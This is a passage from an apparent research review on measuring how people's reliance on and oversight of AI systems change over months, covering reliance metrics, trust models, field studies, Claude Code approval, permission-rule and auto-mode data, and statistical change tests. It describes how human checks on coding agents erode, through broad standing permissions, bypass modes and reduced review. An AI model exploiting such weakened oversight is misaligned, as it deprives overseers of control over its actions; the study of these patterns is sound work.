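The handler may also have agreed with the system before he saw its recommendation. He would then count as accepting it, even though it hadn't influenced him. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore measures appropriate reliance only in cases where the person and the system initially disagreed. It also uses a switch fraction, the share of those cases in which the person switches to the system's answer.

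Schemmer and others (2023) proposed a measure in two parts that has since become common. The person answers first, sees the advice, and answers again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) spells out the terms:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches from a wrong first answer to right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

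*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for example, applies these formulas to lay people who had to tell colds, influenza and dengue apart with an AI's help.

To calculate them for the claims handler, suppose he writes down his own decision before seeing each recommendation. He and the system are both right on 50 claims and both wrong on 8. Only the system is right on 30 claims, and only he is right on 12. At first he switches to the system's right recommendation in 26 of the 30 claims and keeps his own right decision in 6 of the 12, so RAIR is 87 percent and RSR is 50 percent. A year later, with the same system and the same first decisions, he switches in 28 of the 30 and keeps his decision in 1 of the 12, so RAIR has risen to 93 percent and RSR has fallen to 8 percent. He follows good advice slightly more often but has almost stopped resisting bad advice. The switch fraction combines both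 changes into a single rise, from 76 to 93 percent.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which adapts the measure to advice from language models, also combines the two parts into one ratio. It divides the rate at which people switch to right advice by the rate at which they give in to wrong advice. The handler's ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.0, so he now gives in to wrong advice at about the same rate as he switches to right advice.

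The change also affects how many claims he gets right. At first he makes 82 right decisions, more than the 62 he would have made alone or the 80 the system would have. A year later he makes 79, and the insurer would do slightly better without him. If the system had improved instead, he would make 94, one fewer than if he accepted everything, because he would reject two right recommendations and only one wrong one. Few errors would get through in that case because the system is good, and his checking would not help on balance.

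Real interventions can also move the two parts in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that RAIR was between 0.3 and 32.9 percent higher with explanations that included examples than with explanations based only on features (99 percent interval). But RSR was between 1.0 and 24.6 percent lower with the example-based explanations than with no explanation (95 percent interval). The intervals are wide, so the size of either effect is uncertain. A researcher who reported only RAIR would still have recommended the example-based explanations, even though they made people worse at keeping a correct answer.

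The measure has two drawbacks. It discards the cases where person and system agree, which were 58 of the handler's 100, and his RSR is based on only 12. It also requires people to commit to an answer first, which may change how they behave. De Jong lists such commitment among the strategies that reduce overreliance, so a study that collects first answers may find less overreliance than occurs in ordinary work. This could affect most of the literature. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used a step-by-step procedure of this kind. Twenty of the 22 also used novices, who may not respond to advice as an experienced claims handler would.

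For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the handler puts a repair at $4,000, the system suggests $6,000 and he settles on $5,500, the weight is 1,500 / 2,000, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means he ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means he adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the advice matches his first estimate. It measures only how much the advice influenced him, so 0.75 would be good if the repair really cost $6,000 and bad if it cost $4,000.

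### Trust as a running estimate

All these measures compare one period with another. Researchers who model trust try to explain how a person gets from the first to the second. Lee and Moray did this with a time-series model, in which trust depends on trust a moment earlier, on how well the task is going and on whether the automation has just failed. In simplified form:

Trust now = a × trust before + b × performance − c × failure + chance variation

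The first term makes trust change gradually, so one bad moment lowers it without eliminating it. Because the rule is linear, a given failure lowers trust as much on the three-hundredth task as on the third.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a Bayesian model in which experience accumulates and each new event therefore counts for less. It keeps two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones, and predicts trust on a scale from 0 to 1:

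Predicted trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. Guo and Yang estimate both amounts for each person. In one illustration, they use 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. Suppose a user starts with α = 60 and β = 40, so trust is 0.60. If the first task succeeds, α becomes 80 and trust rises to 80 / 120, or 0.67. If it fails, β becomes 90 and trust falls to 60 / 150, or 0.40, which is three times as large a change.

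After 100 tasks with 90 successes, α is 1,860 and β is 540, and trust is about 0.78. One more failure lowers it by less than 0.02. This would be sensible if the system never changed, but suppose an update makes the agent fail on half of its tasks. After ten tasks with the new version, including five failures, the model still predicts trust of 0.71. If people really do update like this, experienced users will be slow to notice when a familiar system gets worse. Guo and Yang assume constant reliability, so their study cannot show whether people update this way when reliability changes.

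In the model, trust also settles at a level that differs from the system's reliability. With the same success and failure amounts as before, trust in a system that is right 80 percent of the time approaches 0.62, because failures weigh more. So a trust score of 0.62 is not evidence that the user underestimates the system. To judge calibration, researchers need to compare reliability with users' behavior, or at least with users' direct estimates of how often the system is right.

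Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. The drones' threat detection was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, and participants rated their trust after every trial. Using the first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, the model predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.072 on a 0-to-1 scale. A version of Lee and Moray's model had an error of 0.101, and a third model, Optimo, had an error of 0.139. The comparison was not entirely even, because Guo and Yang had removed every input except the drones' performance from the older models. Optimo normally also uses the person's actions, such as interventions.

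The error also rose when researchers asked for ratings less often, from 0.059 with a rating every two trials to 0.085 with one every 25. Some people did not fit the model at all. Guo and Yang describe "oscillators", whose trust kept swinging, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. The average for a group with several disbelievers would suggest moderate trust, even though very few members felt it.

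*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) extends these models by treating a person's intervention as a separate event from the robot's successes and failures, in a task where a robot clears a table. People who had trusted the robot more beforehand lost more trust after a failure. *TIP* (2023) adds the trust a person can gain or lose in a robot after hearing a teammate's opinion of it. In a group that shares one agent, both justified warnings and unjustified reputations could spread this way.

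The Bayesian model assumes people see every failure as soon as it happens, which is a weakness here. A developer who has stopped checking her agent doesn't, and she counts the failures she misses as successes. If the agent is right 80 percent of the time and she notices only half of its failures, it appears to her to be right 90 percent of the time, and the model predicts that her trust will rise from 0.62 to 0.78. Higher trust may then lead her to check even less. This loop would raise her trust with no improvement in the agent, but it is inferred from the model, and Guo and Yang did not test it.

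### The complacency experiments of 1993

People can stop noticing an automated system's failures within half an hour. Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) showed this with a simulated flight task. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. If the routine missed a malfunction, the participant had to catch it. For some participants, the routine handled a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5 or 56.25 percent, throughout four 30-minute sessions. For others, the share switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

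Participants whose routine had constant reliability caught about 33 percent of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose routine changed in reliability caught about 82 percent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When people only had to watch the gauges, they caught nearly all of the missed malfunctions, whether reliability changed or not.

The researchers called the low detection rate automation-induced complacency. The single-task result shows that people could see the failures when they had nothing else to do. With three jobs, they had apparently moved their attention to the two that needed their hands. We cannot tell from the detection rate alone whether that was a mistake, because it depends on how serious a missed malfunction is compared with a lapse in tracking or fuel management. But the experiment still established that a system that behaves the same way for long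 enough can make its users miss more malfunctions, even if its reliability does not change.

### Studies lasting from a month to a year

More recent studies have followed people for much longer, but few of them compare behaviour with the system's correctness.

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. Agreement with the AI rose from 23.0 to 28.5 percent, according to the paper's discussion and one caption, but the results text gives the starting value as 20.9 percent. Most of the rise came in the first two weeks, and the further change by week 4 was not statistically significant.

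Rani and colleagues calculated this percentage by searching the transcripts for phrases such as "you're right" and "that makes sense", so it describes how people talked to the chatbot and is not an acceptance rate. Someone can say "that makes sense" without changing her answer, or change it without saying so. Participants also questioned the AI more in week 2 than at the start, so they do not seem to have simply become more passive.

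The study also recorded decisions. Participants changed their minds in 81 percent of the conversations that they began with a wrong answer, and kept their answer in 99 percent of those that they began with a right one. The first figure corresponds roughly to RAIR, but both cover the whole study, so they don't show a trend. The study didn't measure overreliance, because Rani and colleagues had already removed the 6 of 55 items that the AI misjudged, which left participants with little or no wrong advice to resist. When an adviser is nearly always right, growing agreement with it could be good calibration. The researchers interpret it as growing reliance, partly because participants' unassisted accuracy on new items fell by 15.3 percentage points. That drop may be a loss of skill, which is separate from reliance, and the study had no control group that did the same task without AI.

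Participants' own accounts are just as hard to interpret. Rani and colleagues sorted participants into five types, including growing skeptics and people who developed dependence. They use the same quotations from one participant, P48, as an example of both. Her remark that she was "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the facts can support either label.

The logistics professionals who came to trust an imperfect planning system show another limit of this view. De Jong attributes the study to Kahr and others (2025) and reports that it suggests long-term trust depends on transparency, consistency and the professionals' interpersonal values as well as on performance. This finding about trust does not show whether the professionals also accepted more of the system's plans. It also complicates the idea of underreliance. If efficiency defined the right answer, a planner who rejected an efficient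 schedule because it would exhaust a colleague would count as underreliant, although he may have noticed something the system does not take into account.

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. The share who reported using AI daily rose from 52.4 to 95.7 percent. Participants also attempted four mathematical problems, with ChatGPT if they wanted, and accuracy fell from 95.2 percent on the easiest to 47.8 percent on the hardest. These scored answers are behaviour, but they combine the person's work with the chatbot's, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether the person or the chatbot made the mistake. The researchers ran no significance tests, and the samples were small and changed between waves, from 21 people to 36 and then 23, so the rise in daily use may partly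 reflect who took part.

The longest of these studies, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026), collected only ratings, from 114 adults in June 2024, August 2024 and August 2025. Self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20. Over the same period, both positive and negative attitudes to AI weakened, from 3.84 to 3.65 and from 3.45 to 3.17 respectively on a five-point scale.

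The rise in dependence is statistically solid, but the average is still close to the bottom of the scale, and only 41 percent of participants had a higher score at the end. Suh and colleagues distinguish dependence, which is being unable to regulate one's own use, from overreliance, which is accepting a wrong answer. A person could therefore score high on dependence and still check every answer. The study supports one part of the trust-and-reliance tradition, because it suggests that attitudes toward a system can become less favorable while people feel they need it more. It can't show whether participants followed the AI more often, and it has no usage trend because the questions about frequency changed between waves.

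| Study | Duration | Behaviour recorded | Ratings or self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rani and colleagues | 4 weeks | Decisions before and after AI advice; wording of chats | Confidence; comments on learning |
| Hümmer and colleagues | 6 months | Answers to four problems | AI use; confidence in answers |
| Suh and colleagues | 14 months | None | Dependence; attitudes; motivation; AI use |

None of the three provides the data needed to fill in the claims handler's table. Filling it in would require months of records showing whether each piece of advice was correct and whether people accepted it, and some of the advice would have to be wrong.

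### When nobody knows whether the system was right

Knowing which advice was wrong is the hardest of these requirements to meet. The handler's 100 claims came with an answer key, as do the tasks in most experiments, but a developer's work has none. Her agent's change may pass every test and still cause a failure three months later, or it may be correct but hard to maintain. Two experienced programmers may disagree about whether to accept it. A company that sees its code reviewers approve more changes over time has the same problem, because it cannot tell from the approvals which changes should have been approved.

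Companies can later learn from bug reports that some accepted changes were wrong, but these reports are a biased sample. They include only the faults that someone found, and a team that checks less will probably find fewer. They also omit the changes that the developer rejected, since nobody ran them. A company could therefore estimate overreliance, with some undercounting, and still know almost nothing about underreliance. Expert review of a random sample of accepted and rejected changes would be better, though expensive. Researchers can also plant faults so that they know which outputs are wrong, but planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than the agent's own.

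Even a rough estimate of a system's overall reliability can set limits on how many errors a person has accepted. If a person accepts 97 of 100 outputs and the system is right in 80, the person has accepted between 17 and 20 errors. If the system is right in 95, the number is between 2 and 5. Calculating these limits does not require anyone to judge individual outputs. The limits are tightest when people accept nearly everything, which is also when there is most reason to worry. But they are only as good as the reliability estimate, and a developer's agent may be much less reliable on her own codebase than on a public benchmark.

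How much checking is sensible depends on how long checks and repairs take, as well as on reliability. Suppose checking a change takes two minutes. If 2 percent of routine edits are wrong and each mistake takes ten minutes to fix, skipping the check adds 0.2 minutes of repair work on average, so the developer is right to skip it. If 30 percent of database changes are wrong and each takes an hour to fix, skipping the check adds 18 minutes on average, so the developer should check. Every measure in this tradition would count an accepted error the same way in both cases.

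*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer against which to judge an AI's advice. If someone spends a year asking an AI whether to leave her job or forgive her brother, researchers can measure how often she follows its advice and how far it moves her from her first opinion, but they cannot calculate her overreliance because nobody can say which answers were wrong.

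## Third view: change shows in roles and working practices

A reliance score can be calculated only when a person accepts or rejects recommendations. Suppose the claims handler's employer reorganises after a year. The system now pays small claims on its own, the handler writes the rules that decide which claims are small, and a new colleague phones the customers who complain. Nobody accepts or rejects most of the system's decisions any more, so they have no acceptance rate, even though the work has changed far more than it did when the handler's acceptance rate rose from 90 to 97 percent.

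Organisational and field researchers expect the largest changes over months to be in who does which job, who may question whom, and which rules people follow in practice. A researcher who decides in advance what to count can only count the tasks and roles she already knows about, so she will miss a job that appears in month four or an undocumented shortcut that everyone uses. Field researchers therefore watch what people do before deciding what to count.

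### Scanners, surgical robots and a no-fly zone

Stephen Barley (1986), in *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring*, observed two hospital radiology departments for about a year as they started using the same type of CT scanner. He recorded who said what to whom during scans, divided each department's year into phases, and calculated the share of operating decisions the radiologists made in each scan. At one hospital, experienced technologists knew more about the scanner than the radiologists did. They ended up teaching the radiologists, which embarrassed both sides, and the radiologists soon left them to run it. At the other hospital, the technologists were novices who waited for orders, and the radiologists kept far more of the decisions. The same machine led to two divisions of labour, so a study of either hospital alone would have suggested the wrong general rule.

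In *Shadow Learning*, Matthew Beane (2019) compared how trainee surgeons learned traditional and robotic surgery. He observed work at five sites over two years, then interviewed people at 13 leading teaching hospitals. In traditional surgery, trainees help with their hands and gradually do more. A surgeon at a robot's console needs much less help, so trainees spent most of the operation watching. Only a minority became competent, and they did so by bending the rules. They specialised in robotics earlier than they should have, rehearsed with simulators and videos, and operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Counting the operations trainees attended would not have shown that they were getting less practice, or how some of them made up for it.

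Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) uses investigation records to reconstruct a 1994 accident in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The operation had run for three years, and each group had adapted the written procedures to its own work. Helicopter crews kept one identification code for the whole flight, although their orders required a different one inside the no-fly zone, and the controllers in the radar aircraft did not think tracking helicopters was their job. Snook called this practical drift, meaning that local practice slowly moves away from written procedure. Each adaptation worked well locally, and the danger appeared only when groups that had drifted separately had to rely on each other. But Snook chose the case because it ended in disaster, so it can't show how often drift does harm.

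### From field notes to numbers

Field notes convince people that something changed, but two observers may describe the same week differently. To compare January with June, researchers need a coding scheme, which is a written list of categories with rules for applying them. They also need at least two people to apply it separately. Suppose two coders label 100 decisions as the developer's or the agent's, and they agree on 90. If each of them assigns 80 decisions to the agent, they would agree on about 68 by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

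κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is 0.22 / 0.32, or 0.69, which is respectable but less impressive than 90 percent.

In a long study, the coders can change too. After six months, a coder may label as a glance what she would have called a review in the first week. She can guard against this by coding early and late sessions together, in random order and without dates. The same problem arises when a language model does the coding, since a newer model may apply the categories differently. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from volunteers, too many to label by hand. They wrote codebooks and found moderate to high agreement between human coders. They then compared several models' labels with the human ones and used the best model to label the full dataset. Anyone who extends such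 a dataset with a new model should also use it to relabel the old sessions.

#### Role shares

A role share is the fraction of some type of decision or work that one team member handles. Barley's count of radiologists' decisions is an early example. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) applies the idea to Claude Code. A classifier lists the meaningful decisions in a session, sorts them into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it), and attributes each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

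These figures are averages over October 2025 to April 2026, so they give a baseline, not a trend. The mix of work changed over that period. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, while the share spent running and deploying software rose from 14 to 21 percent, and writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to about 20 percent. Role shares therefore have to be measured separately for each type of task. If users make more of the decisions when they fix code than when they deploy it, their overall share will fall as fixing becomes rarer, even if their share within each type of task stays the same.

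#### Sequence analysis

Researchers can also write each session as a series of steps and compare the series. For the developer with the coding agent, a typical session in the first month might be:

prompt, read, approve, edit, read, approve, edit, test, commit

Six months later it might be:

prompt, edit, edit, test, read, commit

The distance between the two sessions is the smallest number of insertions and deletions that turns one into the other. Here it is five, because we delete two "read" and two "approve" steps and insert one "read" after the test. Sociologists borrowed this method from biologists, who use it to compare DNA. Researchers can calculate the distance between every pair of sessions, group similar sessions, and see which groups become more common over the months.

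A count would show that the developer reads once per session instead of twice. The sequence also shows that she now reads the finished work rather than each command before it runs. Long sessions differ from short ones just by having more steps, so researchers usually adjust for length. A log may also contain no "read" step, because software can record that a file was open but not that anyone looked at it.

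#### Relational event models

Sequence analysis compares whole sessions. A relational event model estimates how past exchanges alter the rate of the next one. Carter Butts set out the approach in *A Relational Event Framework for Social Action* (2008). In a simple version:

Rate of messages from i to j = exp(b₀ + b₁ × reply + b₂ × consult)

The first weight, b₀, sets the basic rate. "Reply" is 1 if j has just written to i, and 0 otherwise. "Consult" is 1 if the agent has just asked i for approval and j is a human colleague, and 0 otherwise. Researchers choose the weights that make the observed order of messages most probable.

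Suppose the agent has just asked the developer to approve a command, and the estimates for her first month are b₀ = 0, b₁ = 2.0 and b₂ = 1.4. She then answers the agent at a rate of exp(2.0), or 7.4 messages an hour, and writes to her colleague at a rate of exp(1.4), or 4.1 an hour. The chance that her next message goes to the colleague is 4.1 / (7.4 + 4.1), or about 35 percent. If b₂ has fallen to 0.1 by the sixth month, she writes to the colleague at a rate of 1.1 messages an hour and the chance is about 13 percent. She has mostly stopped asking for a second opinion, even though her approval rate and total number of messages may not have changed.

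But the model can estimate only the effects that researchers include. A researcher who has never seen developers ask each other about commands would leave out "consult" and could not detect its decline, however much data they had. So the model does not replace field observation. It also needs a record of the exchanges, so it cannot account for unrecorded questions that developers ask across a desk.

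### From approving to monitoring

The best-known large-scale evidence of a change in working practice comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026. The researchers followed Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but these come from one product that people use mostly for programming. They also sampled 998,481 single actions from the public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude. These actions cover many more uses, but the researchers could not link them into sessions.

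To study experience, they took Claude Code users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and compared their behaviour at different numbers of sessions. Both increases mentioned earlier come from this comparison. Full auto-approval rose from about 20 percent of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40 percent among more experienced users. Interruptions rose from 5 percent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. A turn starts when Claude begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

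The longest turns nearly doubled in length by January, while the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. From mid-January the longest turns got somewhat shorter. The researchers suggest this may be because the user base doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

They interpret the results as a shift from approving to monitoring. New users check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong or needs redirecting. On this reading, a rising auto-approval share does not mean people have given up oversight. The researchers therefore advise regulators against requiring a person to approve every action, and suggest asking whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene.

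The rise in interruptions supports this, since users who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less. But many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent. In 17 percent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone. In the later data Anthropic published in June, Claude took about ten actions per prompt. If the same holds for experienced users, an interruption rate of 9 percent means they interrupt only about once per 110 actions. That could be enough if they interrupt at the right moments, but the study does not measure how many mistakes they let pass.

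The trend also depends on the unit of measurement. Among Anthropic's own employees, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fall and the rise in interruptions can both be true, because the fall is measured per session across dates, while the rise is measured per turn across users with different amounts of experience. People could interrupt more often as they gain experience while better models give everyone fewer reasons to interrupt.

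The researchers list several limits of their own:

- Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.
- The manual-approval default may explain part of the shift.
- Programmers can test and compare an agent's work before releasing it. The shift may be slower, or take another form, where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.
- Claude itself did the classification, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

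The last point affects a result from the API, where some form of human involvement accompanied 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. In the researchers' checks, Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so both numbers are upper limits. The gap may reflect the same move away from step-by-step approval, or only that approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

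### Permission rules that users write

Claude Code users can also write standing permissions, rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking again. A narrow rule might allow one test command, while a broad one might allow any command that starts with "python". The broad rule permits almost everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Such broad rules are a good example of an emergent practice, since Anthropic built the rules feature but nobody told users to write rules that effectively switch off the prompts.

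*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule for shell commands, a share growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic puts rules that allow any shell command at 5 percent and nearly equivalent ones, such as the Python rule, at another 43 percent, but doesn't say whether these are percentages of all active users or of those with a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

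These rules make approval rates harder to interpret. Suppose the developer gets 100 requests in a week. She approves all 80 requests for Python commands and rejects four of the 20 for other commands, so her approval rate is 96 percent. She then writes the Python rule. The next week she gets only 20 requests, all for other commands, and again rejects four, so her approval rate falls to 80 percent. She looks more careful, but she no longer reviews four fifths of the commands.

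The practice resembles Snook's practical drift. The official procedure still had the agent ask before acting, but many users had made local exceptions that removed most of the questions. A manager who knew only the official procedure would have believed that her developers approved every command. But the accident Snook studied also required that several groups rely on rules the others no longer followed, and counting settings files does not reveal such reliance. Researchers would have to ask, for example, whether a security team still assumes that developers see each command.

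Anthropic published these numbers, along with a 97 percent approval rate and an experiment with planted dangerous commands, to argue for a new default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Still, settings files are better evidence than a survey because they record what people did rather than what they remember doing.

### Who writes the code, and what people check

The SWE-chat data, which come from outside Anthropic's research, show a change in roles. Volunteers installed a program that logs their sessions and attributes each line of saved code to a person or an agent. Baumann and colleagues call a session "vibe coding" if the agent wrote at least 99 percent of the saved lines. The share of such sessions rose from under 20 percent to over 50 percent over eight months in 2026.

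| Who wrote the saved code | Share of sessions, whole period |
|---|---|
| The person alone | 25.0% |
| Both | 33.9% |
| The agent, at least 99% of it | 41.1% |

Across all sessions, agents wrote 55.3 percent of the saved lines on average, but few sessions were close to that average. In a quarter of all sessions, the person wrote every saved line and used the agent for other jobs, such as explaining existing code or finding a bug. An approval rate would not show whether an agent was explaining code or writing all of it.

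People kept directing the agents even as they wrote less code themselves. Users corrected an agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7 percent of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5 percent. In vibe-coding sessions, 65.0 percent of what the agent wrote ended up in the saved code, compared with 55.9 percent in sessions where both wrote. Baumann and colleagues note that this could mean better output or less scrutiny. According to an automatic scanner, vibe-coded work also introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per saved line as code that people wrote alone. That makes it harder to attribute the higher share of saved code to quality alone, though the tasks may have differed. The volunteers are early adopters who agreed to public logging, and their number grew during the study, so part of the trend may come from who joined.

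Developers may also check one part of an agent's work carefully and hardly look at another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands or reading files with passwords, without close review. The figure was 67 percent among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A researcher who measured only code review would therefore learn little about how carefully these people approve actions. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show the changed lines of code, reported less careless approval for four of the seven action types.

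The survey also offers evidence on whether monitoring has replaced approval. Of the developers surveyed, 57 percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. But 65 percent cited a misunderstood task or wrong direction as a reason for intervening, while only 34 percent cited a risky or destructive command. Monitoring may therefore work well for keeping an agent on task but give less protection against dangerous actions. Wu and colleagues propose testing whether people who watch and interrupt also look less closely at approval requests. They cannot test this with their own data because they surveyed each developer only once and relied on self-reports.

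The freedom developers gave their agents depended much more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2.1 percent. Researchers can therefore detect a change in practice more reliably by following the same people, since replacing some of them could easily shift the average.

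### Managing agents becomes a job

In October 2026, Anthropic released *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of its own workforce. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded with what the researchers call meta-work: monitoring chains of agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing. Meta-work rose from 10 to 22 percent of employees' interactive Claude sessions, according to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune article about the study.

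Field researchers say a fixed measure will miss this kind of change. Managing agents only became a large job once employees had many of them, and someone had to recognise it as a type of work before anyone could count it. Anthropic's June study sorted sessions into nine types, including directing other agents, which together with testing made up only 5 percent of sessions. The 5 and 22 percent can't be compared directly, because the June study covered all users and meta-work includes more than directing agents. To measure a trend, a company would have to apply the new category to its old sessions as well.

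Whole jobs changed too. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a product design team that wrote short texts for Anthropic's website until the spring, when it handed that work to AI and began writing prompts and evaluations for Claude. The team's approval rate for AI-written text would be a poor measure of that change. Junior employees' share of the technical staff also fell from 21 to 14 percent after early 2025. If the remaining work is mostly supervising agents, the juniors could face the same problem as Beane's trainees, who had to learn an operation by watching it. The study does not measure whether they are learning less.

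A session spent checking on agents may take two minutes or two hours, so the share of such sessions doesn't measure how much working time they take. Other companies may not change in the same way or as fast, because Anthropic sells the product and expects its staff to use it. One employee described constant pressure to use Claude for everything.

### A new default breaks the series

Until August 2026, when a session had no approval prompts, the user had usually done something to remove them. Auto mode began as an optional preview, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Its classifier examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

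On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Anthropic had announced a week earlier. Users who had set their own default kept it, though Anthropic might ask some of them once whether they wanted to switch. Auto mode remained optional for Enterprise and API customers for the time being. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

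| How an action gets permission | When the user decides |
|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Each time |
| Standing permission | Once, when writing the rule |
| Bypass mode | Once, when switching it on |
| Auto mode by default | Only if the classifier's blocks lead to a question |

Suppose 1,000 new users each start one session in July, and 200 of them turn on full auto-approval. In September another 1,000 start, and 900 keep the new default, auto mode. An analyst who counts auto mode as full auto-approval will see the share rise from 20 percent to at least 90. An analyst who counts only sessions with no checks at all may see it fall below 20, because people who dislike prompts no longer have to turn them off. Either way, the September users may be just as careful as the July ones.

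People who joined after 14 August start in auto mode, while some older users have set manual approval as their default. Experienced users could now appear to approve by hand more often than new ones, reversing the February pattern even if no one has changed their habits. Counts of standing permissions also become less informative, because auto mode ignores very broad rules until the user switches to another mode.

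Surveys have the same problem. Wu and colleagues surveyed people in August and September 2026 about the past month, and 79 percent of respondents used Claude Code. Some of them may have described their approval habits from before the new default, and others their habits from a period when they saw few prompts. The survey also had no question about standing permissions, so "I often approve without close review" could refer to a quick click or to a rule set months earlier.

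An analyst can't repair the old series by adjusting its level, because the number now measures something else. She can end it on 14 August and begin a new one that records what allowed each action (a user, a standing rule, bypass mode or the classifier) and whether the user chose that setting or left it unchanged. If older logs contain enough detail, she can recalculate the months before August in the same way. The change should affect role shares less, because users can still decide what to build under any permission settings. Interruption rates are harder to compare across the change, since the classifier may now stop some actions that users used to stop themselves.

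## Has anything changed? Telling change from noise

Suppose that, over a long period, a reviewer has approved 30 percent of a coding agent's changes at first sight. This week she approved 20 of 50, or 40 percent. She may have become more lenient, or she may have received a few more easy changes than usual. Even if she and the agent stay the same, chance will move her weekly rate more than six points away from 30 percent in over a quarter of weeks. Entropy curves, overreliance rates and role shares also fluctuate by chance, so all three views need a rule for deciding when a difference is too large to be chance.

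### One person, measured twice

Psychotherapy researchers needed such a rule to decide whether an individual patient had improved. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, divided the change in a patient's score by the change that measurement error alone would typically produce. They called the result the reliable change index:

Standard error of one score = SD × √(1 − reliability)

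Standard error of a difference = √2 × standard error of one score

Reliable change index = (second score − first score) / standard error of a difference

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's scores spread. Reliability is the share of that spread that comes from real differences between people rather than from error. In Jacobson and Truax's example, the SD is 7.5 and the reliability is 0.80, so the standard error is 3.35 for one score and 4.74 for a difference between two scores. A patient whose score goes from 32.5 to 47.5 has an index of 15 / 4.74, or 3.16. Error alone would push the index beyond 1.96 in either direction only 5 percent of the time, so they conclude that she has changed. On this measure, a change of less than 9.3 points would not be enough to conclude that.

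The index assumes that errors are normally distributed and about equally large for everyone. It usually goes wrong because researchers choose an unsuitable reliability figure. In the AI-use survey by Suh and colleagues, for example, the overall score for motivation to use AI runs from 1 to 4 and has an SD of 0.65. Its reliability is 0.91 based on how closely each person's answers in one sitting agreed with each other (internal consistency), but 0.75 based on the correlation between the same people's scores a year apart (test–retest reliability). A participant has to move by 0.54 points to count as changed with the first figure, and by 0.90 with the second. Someone who moved by 0.7 therefore counts as changed only with the first, and readers may never notice which figure was used.

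The 0.54 threshold is too low because internal consistency doesn't capture how people's answers vary from day to day. The 0.90 threshold is too high because some people really do change over a year, which weakens the correlation. If the weaker correlation came only from error, the 0.54 threshold would flag about 24 percent of unchanged people as having changed.

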